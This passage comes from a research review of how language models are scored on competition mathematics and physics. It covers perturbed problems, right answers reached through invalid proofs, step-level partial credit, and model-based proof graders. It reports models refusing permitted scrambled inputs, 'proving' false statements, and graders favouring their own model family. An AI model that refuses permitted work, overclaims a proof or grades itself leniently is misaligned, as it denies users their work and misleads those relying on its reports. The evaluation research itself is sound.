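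Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set. When they took this into account, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that its difficulty was with calculation. For all but two models, they found an explanation other than patterns learnt in training.

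These objections don't apply to the irrelevant remarks, which lowered the scores of all 25 models significantly. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated that test with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. Because the original problems with remarks were never published, Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 problems. On the full set, scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which remarks were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. It rejected, for example, a remark that bags of the same kind held 8 kilograms last season, which a reader might take as a hint. On the 117 problems, the drop was at most 2 points and not distinguishable from zero.

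This supports the view that many of the errors came from ambiguous remarks. But a language model filtered the problems, and it may have removed those that confuse language models. A second model kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the drops were still not significant. Ambiguity doesn't explain the errors on the kiwi problem well, though, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

### Competition problems

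Yao and colleagues created up to five versions of each problem they could convert from three school competitions. The hardest set came from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and they could convert 25 of its 30 problems. They report the average score across versions and the share of problems solved in every version, both as percentages.

| Model | Original AIME 2025 | Average over versions | All versions right |
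|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.6 | 75.7 | 61.6 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Most of the drop comes from the all-or-nothing rule, which requires a model to answer every version correctly. For o4-mini-high, the new numbers account for 6.4 points and the rule for another 10.3. The average decline of 72.9% reported in the abstract for this set is for the six models with 7 billion parameters under this rule. Their average scores fell by only 14%. It would be fairer to ask the original question five times as well and require five right answers.

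The score for all versions still shows how errors are spread across problems. If o4-mini-high had an 87% chance of answering each question correctly, regardless of the problem, it would get all five versions right on about half of the problems. It did so on 76.7%, so its errors were concentrated on certain problems, and it solved most of the others reliably.

Giving a problem new numbers doesn't test whether a solver would notice that its usual method no longer applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making two edited versions of 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH dataset. The edits were equally small, but the original method still worked on the first version of each problem and not on the second. The model o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the first versions and 78.5% on the second. All 18 models tested did worse on the second versions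 than on the originals.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the edited problem, the three speak in a set order. The chance that the second speaker sits next to both the first and the third is 1/36, because the second must be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

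Huang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop on the second set comes from the problems being harder. They read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to remembered methods or assumptions.

### Models of 2026

The strongest recent models lose little accuracy on most of these tests, but there are exceptions. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes the text layout of mathematics problems but not the problems themselves. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while models with public weights lost much more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled texts.

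*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asks models to work out what a short program does and then changes the program's input. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at about 99% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano at about 97%. A high score on the original questions therefore doesn't guarantee one on the altered questions. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also reports drops for frontier models on altered olympiad-style problems. All the models named here already have successors.

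### Reading a drop and reading a pass

A lower score on new versions can come from memorised problems, harder arithmetic, ambiguous wording or refusals, as well as from invalid reasoning. Researchers can separate some of these causes. To test for memorisation, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) keeps the problem the same and changes only the wording. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both wordings, so a higher score on the original suggests that it memorised the published text. To rule out harder arithmetic, an examiner can keep the numbers as small as before or give the model a calculator.

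A pass shows that the solver has a procedure that works on the numbers drawn, but some researchers infer more from it. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) takes success on three versions as a sign that a model solved the problem by reasoning. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate problems, describes the share of problems solved in every version as a measure of "true reasoning".

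Suppose we mark some points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside, with no three lines crossing at the same point. For 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points there are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A solver that doubles the count for each new point gets all five versions right, but for 6 points it answers 32 when the correct answer is 31.

A sixth version exposes that solver, but sometimes unjustified reasoning gives the right answer in every version. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². A solver that noticed this for n = 1, 2 and 3 and assumed it always holds will be right for every n without having justified the rule.

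## Competition mathematics: correct answers with invalid solutions

When a solver assumes a pattern that is true for every number, changing the numbers in the problem won't reveal the unproved assumption, so somebody has to read the solution. In 2025, several research groups had people read solutions to competition mathematics problems. Some competitions ask only for an answer, such as the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Others, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), ask for proofs, and graders give each proof up to 7 points. To find false positives (correct answers with invalid solutions), researchers can grade solutions to answer-only problems as proofs.

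### The Open Proof Corpus

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest of these studies, *The Open Proof Corpus*. They collected 5,062 solutions by six language models to 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges, who had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it in their countries, marked each solution as correct or incorrect and accepted 43% of them.

The prompt required the models to write a full proof, explain each step and skip no calculations. The judges accepted a solution if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, so they didn't reject one for a small slip or an easily checked missing case. They rejected solutions that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, or extended a pattern without proving it. Because the prompt had forbidden skipping steps, the judges assumed that a model couldn't derive a step it called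 trivial.

One of the rejected arguments, from DeepSeek's R1, concerns three positive numbers whose product is 1 and a sum S built from them. R1 derived S ≥ 3 − T/3, where T is the sum of their cube roots, and T ≥ 3, then concluded that S ≥ 2. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from these inequalities, because a larger T weakens the first one. If T is 6, the first inequality gives only S ≥ 1.

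Two judges read about 10% of the solutions independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

### What requiring a valid proof cost

Dekoninck and colleagues compared answers with proofs on 112 problems from four competitions that ask only for an answer. The problems came from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. The judges read only solutions with the right answer, and the researchers then estimated how often each model gave both a right answer and a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

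The paper also reports that 59.5% of o3's answers contain a correct proof. If this is a share of all problems, o3's final-answer accuracy was between about 84% and 89%, depending on whether the loss of almost 30% is relative or in percentage points. In that case, the judges rejected about 30% to 33% of its right answers. If 59.5% is a share of the right answers, they rejected 40.5% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they rejected 8% or 9% of the right answers.

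With at most 112 solutions per model, the margin of error is about 9 points for o3 and 5 points for Gemini, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The judges' own errors matter more for Gemini. If they wrongly reject 5% of valid proofs and wrongly accept 5% of invalid ones, a true rate of about 3% would be measured as 8%. But judges disagreed mostly because one had overlooked a mistake, and overlooked mistakes make the measured rate too low.

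When a model got a wrong answer, the researchers ran it again to get a right one for the judges. This can raise the measured share of false positives, because it gives hard problems as much weight as easy ones. In the first section's example of an easy and a hard set of problems, just under 90% of all right answers had valid derivations, because most right answers came from the easy set. With exactly one right answer per problem, the share would be 81%.

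Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. Only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of these. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist at the point where it seemed to be stuck, often when the problem it was solving had nothing to do with geometry.

### Four kinds of mistake

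*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied older and mostly weaker models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math families. Human reviewers read the solutions with correct answers and looked for four kinds of error, ignoring minor slips that didn't affect the answer. The paper gives an example of each kind.

- **A jump in reasoning.** An AIME problem asks for a remainder after division by 1,000. Llama-3.1-70B announced seven steps, such as "derive a formula" and "simplify the formula", carried out none of them, and gave the right answer, 245.
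- **A logical error.** The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed that the expression equals 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1. This gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and the right answer, 17. The model checked that this example is allowed but not that no other does better.
- **A calculation error.** Another problem depends on the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The same Qwen model calculated the sum as 3.318 when it is about 3.847. Both begin with 3.
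- **A conceptual error.** One problem defines a number as a tower of powers with 24 copies of 24 and asks for its last digit. The model built a tower with only four copies. The last digit is 6 in both cases, because any even power of 24 ends in 6.

The last two mistakes leave the final answers correct only because each problem requires so little of the result. If the third problem had required the sum to one decimal place, the answer would have been wrong. A more detailed answer to the second problem wouldn't expose the missing argument, because the example is the best one.

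Wang and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of right answers whose solutions contain such an error. On the AIME, the rate was much higher for the general-purpose Llama models than for the Qwen models, which specialise in mathematics. Even Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it made more jumps and logical errors. For the largest Qwen model, the rate rose with the difficulty of the test, as the formula for lucky answers would suggest. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in written solutions, had also drawn attention to right answers with faulty steps.

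### Why many attempts make it worse

Researchers often let a model try a problem many times. The measure called pass@N counts the problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer. Suppose that each attempt produces a valid solution with probability v and a lucky right answer with probability u. Then

chance of passing = 1 − (1 − v − u)ᴺ,

while the chance of at least one valid solution is only 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ.

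If a model can't solve a problem but has a 1% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of giving the correct answer at least once in 256 attempts. Blind guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers succeeds 23% of the time with 256 attempts. Extra attempts hardly matter on a problem that the model usually solves, because it answers correctly within the first few. The later gains therefore come from the problems where valid solutions are rarest.

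Best-of-N is less exposed than pass@N to lucky solutions. Both use N attempts, but in best-of-N a second model picks the most promising one, so a lucky solution counts only if it is chosen. When Wang and colleagues scored only the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-72B on the AIME, pass@N was far above best-of-N. The difference was much smaller when people read the solutions.

Pass@N overstates how much a model could improve by choosing perfectly among its attempts, because for some problems the only attempts with the right answer are false positives, which lack a valid solution. Best-of-N also lets false positives through, and the gap between its score on answers and its score on valid solutions persisted as the number of attempts grew.

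### Inequalities

The largest drops in score in these studies come from a test of inequalities. For *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), IMO medallists wrote 200 new problems with answers that a program can check. About half require finding the best constant in an inequality, and the others require choosing which of several relations, such as ≤ or >, holds between two expressions.

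It is often much easier to guess the answer to such a problem than to prove it. One of the training problems asks for the largest C such that

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²)

is never below C. If we try only equal values of a, b and c, the sum is smallest when all three are ½, where it equals 3√2/2. That is the right answer, but we haven't shown that unequal values can't give a smaller sum. The reference solution proves this with Minkowski's inequality, a general result about sums of square roots like these.

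In this study, language models checked the solutions. One checked the final answer, and four others looked for a conclusion drawn from a few examples, a gap in the logic, an improper use of rounded numbers, or a calculation error. A solution had to pass all five checks. On a set of solutions that people had labelled, the models agreed with the labels 91% of the time on conclusions drawn from a few examples, 96% on logical gaps, 96% on rounded numbers, and 71% on calculation errors. The table below gives some of the study's results in percent, with the last column calculated from the other two.

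| Model | Right answer | Right answer and all steps accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 92 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 76 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 9.5 | 85 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 3.0 | 92 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 43 |

Of these six models, o3 has the lowest score for final answers but the highest for complete solutions. Its low answer score is probably partly due to a limit of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per response. With a higher limit, its score for complete solutions levelled off at about 31%. The 10,000-token limit held Gemini 2.5 Pro to 7% on answers and 6% on complete solutions.

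### Why the rates differ so much

Graders rejected the solutions behind 8% to more than 90% of correct answers, depending on the study and the model. The model alone doesn't explain this range. On Open Proof Corpus problems, o4-mini justified its correct answers more often than o3 did, but on the inequalities, the checks rejected the solutions behind 76% of o4-mini's correct answers and only 43% of o3's.

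Difficulty accounts for some of the variation. Dekoninck and colleagues also found more invalid proofs on the harder problems with checkable answers, and most of all in geometry. Problems from the IMO shortlist, from which the organisers choose the IMO problems, are among the hardest. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) found that no model they tested solved more than 5% of the shortlist problems correctly. If invalid derivations reached the right answer more than about 5% of the time, most right answers to such problems would come from invalid solutions. A few months later, the best model in the Open Proof Corpus solved 18% of the shortlist problems in the corpus's main set, although differences in grading may explain part of this increase.

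The number of false positives also depends on how easily a solver can guess the answer. A solver can often find the best constant in an inequality by trying a few values. Choosing a relation at random succeeds one time in six, compared with one time in a thousand for a random guess at an AIME answer. If an inequality test and the AIME were equally hard to solve properly, the inequality test should therefore produce more false positives.

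The studies also gave the models different instructions. Dekoninck and colleagues told the models that people would grade the proof and deduct marks for unexplained steps. Sheng and colleagues asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". Wang and colleagues used the standard prompts for these models, which were designed for tests that check the final answer, but their readers still counted missing steps as errors. A model could therefore lose credit for omitting a step that it would have written out if the prompt had asked for it.

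Finally, the judges in the Open Proof Corpus allowed small slips, whereas Sheng and colleagues required a solution to pass every check. If four checks each independently reject 5% of valid solutions by mistake, about 19% of valid solutions fail at least one. This effect is too small to explain a drop from 71.5% to 6%, but it makes the 6% figure lower than it should be.

### When is a short solution invalid?

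Many of the faults these studies found in solutions are omissions, and a solution can omit steps without being wrong. On the inequality test, an average of 85% of solutions failed the check for logical gaps, while only 7% failed the check for calculation errors. Mathematicians often skip steps they expect the reader to supply, so few published proofs would be valid if every omission counted as an error.

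In the problem with the answer 17, the missing half is short. Let f(x) = ax² + bx + c. Then

- a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½), so |a| is at most 8,
- b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1), so |b| is at most 8,
- c = f(0), so |c| is at most 1.

The total can't exceed 17. The model's solution gives no reason for the values chosen at three points, and nothing in it suggests the argument for this bound, though an expert who saw the argument quickly might regard the solution as merely terse.

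Better evidence for the reply comes from an experiment with newer models. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, gave models 382 competition problems and counted a solution only if it had the right answer and a complete justification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93.4%. When the prompt strongly urged it to be brief, its score fell by 31.7 points, to about 62%. The median drop across 11 models was 10.9 points. Petrov and colleagues attribute the drops to models skipping important steps or asserting them without proof.

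GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently justify many of the answers it left unjustified when asked to be brief. An incomplete solution is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a valid derivation, especially if the prompt didn't ask for one. Recent models also work through a problem at length before they write the solution. Petrov and colleagues scored only the final text, so a step missing from it may have appeared in the earlier work.

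This reply doesn't work for every case. Llama-3.1-70B's answer of 245 came with a list of headings and no mathematics, so a reader would have to solve the whole problem to fill the gap. A reasonable test is whether a competent reader can supply the missing step by routine work. The rules of the Open Proof Corpus come close to this, but under them a solution also fails if it outlines a long piece of algebra and gives only the result. Some of o3's rejected proofs may therefore have been valid but too short, and the loss of almost 30% would include these along with proofs that contain false steps.

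### Proofs by the models of 2026

Scores on proof competitions rose quickly after these studies. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report from the MathArena project. A panel of language models graded these solutions, and people then reviewed all of them. The report also gives each model's average score on competitions that require only final answers.

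| Model | Answer competitions (%) | USAMO 2026 proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 |

The two columns cover different problems, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a false positive rate. For the two GPT models, the difference would be negative. The table shows that answer scores remained a poor guide to proof writing. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 4 points behind GPT-5.4 on answers but 48 points behind on proofs. The USAMO has only six problems, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

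Results from the IMO show similar progress. The leading models of 2025 outperformed the top 1% of human participants across the competitions in *MathArena* (2025), yet they scored below 40% on that year's IMO, which requires proofs. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems on the 2026 IMO. The graders gave 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. Another language model audited each solution, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

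*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Official IMO graders also marked this system's proofs and gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than the threshold for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, although automatic graders had given those two proofs more credit.

Measuring how far the gap between answers and proofs has narrowed requires both scores on the same problems. The 382 problems used by Petrov and colleagues come closest to providing this. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a right answer with a complete justification on 93.4% of them, so it gave a right answer without one on at most 6.6%. For GPT-5.4, the limit is 13.7%. In 2025, judges rejected the solutions behind at least about 30% of o3's right answers. The comparison is rough because the problems differ and a language model checked the newer solutions.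 In a sample of 200, that checker wrongly accepted 10 incomplete solutions, so the true limits could be several points higher.

The gap has not closed for all recent models. Petrov and colleagues graded 200 solutions in two ways, by checking only the final answer and by using GPT-5.4 to grade the whole proof. The two methods disagreed on 27% of the solutions, presumably nearly always because the answer was right but GPT-5.4 rejected the proof. If the sample was typical of the 13 models in the main comparison, which succeeded on 54% of problems on average, about a third of the right answers lacked a complete justification. That is close to o3's rate in 2025, though on different problems.

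For *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded proofs in university-level mathematics by five models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. The models did almost perfectly on problems with a standard procedure but had trouble with some parts of discrete mathematics, where a proof may require constructing an example. In analysis, they often earned high partial marks for proofs that were not fully rigorous.

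Models that write strong proofs can also be too willing to claim they have proved something. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test that asks models to prove false statements, made by altering statements from recent research papers. Any "proof" of such a statement must contain an invalid step, and these problems have no final answer that could be correct despite the error. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.4 passed only 37.7% of the time, despite scoring 95.2% on the USAMO. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%.

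## Giving partial credit for the steps of a written solution

A grader who can only accept or reject a solution gives a proof with one slip the same mark as an empty page. School examiners avoid this by giving marks for individual steps. In British mathematics exams, for example, mark schemes usually separate method marks, for applying a suitable method, from accuracy marks, for getting the right result with it.

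Suppose a spring launches a ball horizontally off a table, and the question asks how far away the ball lands. The spring has stiffness k and compression x, the ball has mass m, and the table has height h. The solution has three stages.

1. The spring's energy becomes the ball's, ½kx² = ½mv², so the launch speed is v = x√(k/m).
2. The ball falls a height h = ½gt², so the fall takes t = √(2h/g).
3. The distance is d = vt = x√(2kh/(mg)).

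Each of the three stages carries one method mark and one accuracy mark, so the question is worth 6 marks. Suppose a pupil writes t = √(h/g) instead of t = √(2h/g) in the second stage and gets the wrong distance. The solution would score 0 on final-answer accuracy, but the examiner gives both marks for the speed and the method marks for the other two stages, 4 in all. Some schemes also allow follow-through, where the examiner checks the last line against the pupil's own value of t. The pupil then also gets the accuracy mark for the last stage, for a total of 5.

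Many mark schemes give full marks for a correct answer without working, unless the question asks pupils to show it. Method marks therefore help pupils with wrong answers more than they help markers identify correct answers reached by luck.

Benchmarks for language models differ in how they give partial credit. In *PhysAlign* (2026), human experts grade worked solutions, giving credit for key formulas and conclusions. *TriPhysBench* (2026) uses a language model to mark the observations, formula, derivation and conclusion separately, with weights of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, so a correct conclusion without supporting work earns a fifth of the marks. *PHYRD* (2026) gives credit for a subquestion only if every conclusion, necessary derivation and condition is right, but accepts any valid method.

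### A graph of formulas

*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents the reference solution as a graph. Each formula is a node, with an arrow to every formula that depends on it. In the ball problem, arrows lead from v and t to d. No arrow connects v and t, because a solver can find them in either order, whereas a numbered list of steps would have to put one first.

The scoring works as follows.

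1. A rule-based program looks for formulas in the solution that are equivalent to formulas in the graph.
2. It gives credit for each match and for everything the matched formula depends on, directly or indirectly. These formulas together are the ancestor closure of the matches.
3. If all formulas count equally, the score is the share of the graph's formulas that receive credit.

The pupil who left out the 2 matches the reference only on v and scores 1/3. This one slip loses credit for both t and d, because the program compares d with the reference instead of checking whether it follows from the pupil's own t. A solver that combines the stages and writes the correct d without stating t gets full marks, which seems fair, since d depends on the fall time whether or not the solver writes it down.

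But a solver that remembers or guesses the formula for d also gets full marks. If every formula in the graph leads to the final one, a correct final formula gets full marks however it was found. This kind of step score can rank solutions with wrong answers, but it can't show whether the derivation of a right answer is valid.

The program uses no language model, so its results are repeatable. On the *PRISM Physics* web page, the researchers report closer agreement with expert marks. However, the 2026 physics audit found that this benchmark's answer check rejected correct formulas because of their notation. A rule-based step matcher with the same fault would take marks off correct steps.

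### A list of required steps

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, wrote 150 mathematical problems that need little calculation but several connected deductions. For each problem, they listed the 2 to 10 intermediate claims that a solution must establish. Their Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score (HCRS) runs from 0 to 10.

1. The language model Gemini 3 Pro compares each of the solution's N steps with the list and accepts or rejects it. Paraphrases are fine. The base score is 10 times the share of steps accepted.
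2. If the reference has L steps, let r = |N − L|/L. The program deducts 4r·eʳ points for the difference in length, or one and a half times as much if the solution is shorter than the reference. The maximum deduction is 3.
3. It deducts another 5 points if the first step is wrong, and less if the first error comes later. The schedule reflects how often the tested models first went wrong at each step.
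4. A negative total becomes 0.

These are the scores for some solutions to a problem with five reference steps.

| Solution | Base score | Length deduction | First-error deduction | HCRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, all accepted | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 steps, all accepted | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 steps, all accepted | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 steps, first one rejected | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 steps, first one rejected | 8.75 | 3 | 5 | 0.75 |

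Zheng and colleagues collected 2,100 solutions from 14 models. Of the 996 with the right answer, 66 (6.6%) had an HCRS of 3 or less, and they call these "lucky guesses". Judging by the table, some of the 66 may be sound, because a single rejected step at the start is enough to bring a solution down to 3, even if the judge rejected it only because it wasn't on the list. The other 930 may include unsound solutions, since a five-step solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid last step scores more than 3.

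The reference solution can also be wrong. In the paper's sample problem, a player must make 6 from the numbers 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30. Each multiplication or division earns 2 points, each addition or subtraction earns 1, and reaching the target earns 6. The reference solution is (78 ÷ 2 ÷ 13) + (91 − 1) ÷ 30, which earns 14 points, supposedly the maximum. But 13 × 30 ÷ (78 × 2 − 91) × 1 also equals 6 and earns 15. A score of 16 is impossible because it would take five multiplications or divisions, and nothing would cancel the factor 7 in 91. A solver that found the 15-point solution would get no credit for its answer, and might lose credit for its steps too.

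### Grading each step on its own merits

The benchmark in *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 11,586 problems from the training material of physics Olympiad contestants. Its scoring doesn't compare a solution's steps with a reference derivation, because physics problems often have several valid solutions.

1. A language model splits the solution into its key steps.
2. It gives each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but there is a local slip or a missing condition, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant.
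3. The solution's score is the average over its steps.
4. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) do this independently, and the final score is their average.

In the ball problem, the pupil gets 1 for the speed and 0.5 for the time. For the distance, a judge that allows follow-through gives 1, for an average of 0.83, while a judge that sees only a wrong formula gives 0, for an average of 0.50. The published definitions of the three grades don't specify which score for the distance is right.

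The score also depends on how the judge divides the solution. If the judge splits the correct first stage into three steps, the lower score rises from 0.50 to 0.70. HCRS deducts for length, which discourages such padding but also penalises thorough solutions. Xu and colleagues rely on the judge to identify the important steps.

All 18 models in the study scored higher on steps than on answers. Grok-4.2 got 33.7% of the answers right and scored 47.6 out of 100 on steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.1% right and scored 49.6. Even if every right answer earned full marks for its steps, the steps in wrong answers must have averaged about 30 for Opus and 21 for Grok. But Opus was one of the three judges and Grok wasn't, so Opus's two-point lead is weak evidence that its steps were better.

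### When a solver takes another route

The three designs differ most in how they treat a valid method that isn't the reference method. A solver can find where the ball lands from the equation of its path, h = gd²/(2v²), without calculating t. With the graph of formulas, it gets full marks if d is right. If it makes an error in the last line, it gets 1/3, while a solver that wrote down t and then made the same error gets 2/3. With a list of required steps, the score depends on the number of steps and on whether the judge accepts the path equation as a substitute for the fall time. Grading without reference steps avoids both problems, but the judge must then rely on its own knowledge of physics to catch invalid steps.

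Zheng and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge with and without the reference steps. They measured its agreement with human marks by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.436 with the steps and 0.608 with only the problem and the reference answer. This is surprising because the human graders gave up to 7 of their 10 points for covering the reference steps. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the judge was better at recognising valid alternatives when it didn't have the steps.

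However, the human graders gave the other 3 points for a correct answer, so the judge without the steps may have agreed with them more because it relied on the answer. Its instructions are to recheck its verdicts only if the solution's answer is wrong. This makes it less likely to catch invalid steps in solutions with correct answers, where final-answer accuracy also misses them.

In physics, Xu and colleagues compared their three judges with human experts on 800 solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average error ranged from 0.06 in mechanics to 0.13 in optics. Two human experts agreed at a rate of 0.95, and pairs of judges agreed at rates of 0.81 to 0.87. GPT-5.2 and a human expert disagreed about a problem in which two identical balls at temperatures T₀ and 2T₀ come into contact. The solution correctly found the entropy change, mc ln(9/8), using a standard formula for each ball.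 GPT-5.2 gave the step 0.5 because the solution hadn't described the reversible process behind the formula, but the expert thought the formula needed no further justification and gave it 1.

### Marking schemes for proofs

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models can mark proofs on the 0–7 scale used in mathematical Olympiads. Experts marked 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 competition problems. The experts used marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn up from reference solutions, and judged about 85% of these schemes to be reasonable.

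One problem from the 2025 USAMO is to prove that any polynomial satisfying certain conditions has a nonreal root. The reference solution assumes all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. The scheme divides the 7 points as follows.

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case.
- 2 points for removing one root at a time and showing that two of the resulting polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same place.
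- 2 points for deducing that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row.
- 2 points for proving that this can't happen if its roots are all real and different.

A proof that stops after the second stage gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed last stage gets at most 5. Working out specific examples or naming relevant theorems earns no points.

Ma and colleagues then had six models mark the same proofs with different kinds of help. For five of the models, the table shows the average distance from the expert mark, in points. The number in brackets is how far the model's marks were too high (+) or too low (−) on average.

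| Grader | Problem only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 (+0.9) | 1.3 (+0.5) | 1.1 (−0.4) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| GPT-5 | 1.7 (+1.0) | 1.4 (+0.8) | 1.0 (−0.2) | 1.1 (+0.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 (+1.5) | 1.9 (+1.3) | 1.1 (+0.2) | 1.3 (+0.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 (+2.6) | 2.7 (+2.5) | 1.3 (+0.4) | 1.4 (+0.7) |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 (+2.6) | 2.4 (+1.9) | 1.8 (+1.0) | 2.2 (+1.8) |

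Without a marking scheme or reference solution, all six graders were too generous. o3 was most generous with poor proofs, giving an average of 1.7 points too many when the experts gave 0 to 2. The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution, probably because it specifies how much each part of an unfinished proof is worth. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all six graders more generous than they were with the scheme alone, though for o3 this cancelled a tendency to mark too low.

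This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that reference steps made Gemini 3 Pro a worse judge. Ma and colleagues got the best results from o3 when it was instructed to follow the scheme but give equal credit for other valid approaches. With instructions to follow the scheme strictly, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 points and its marks were too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to give higher marks than o3, did better with the strict instructions.

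The final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 marks. Its average error is 0.93 points, and 78% of its marks are within one point of the expert mark. Two experts marking the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader used the experts' own marking schemes, though, and o3's marks became less accurate when the researchers substituted newly generated schemes.

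In its worst errors, ProofGrader gives too many points to proofs that imitate the marking scheme's structure or use advanced methods, even when a central claim is false. It also mistakes fatal errors for minor gaps. At other times it gives too few points, because it counts one flaw twice or penalises proofs for not justifying trivial steps. Some graders also favoured proofs from their own model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many, but marked o3's proofs almost correctly on average.

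Scoring proofs on a scale is more useful for choosing between them than marking them correct or incorrect, which matters if the grader is to supply rewards in training. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs that ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a grader that could only label proofs "correct" or "incorrect". Always picking the best of the 16 would have averaged 4.62.

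### Leniency on university proofs and school exams

Seven models also graded the more than 1,300 proofs in *QEDBENCH*. The experts passed 67.7% of them. DeepSeek-V3 came closest with 72.2%, but this overstates its agreement with the experts because its false negatives and false positives largely cancel out in the pass rate. It rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed and passed 39.6% of those they had failed, or about 83 false negatives and 128 false positives per 1,000 proofs.

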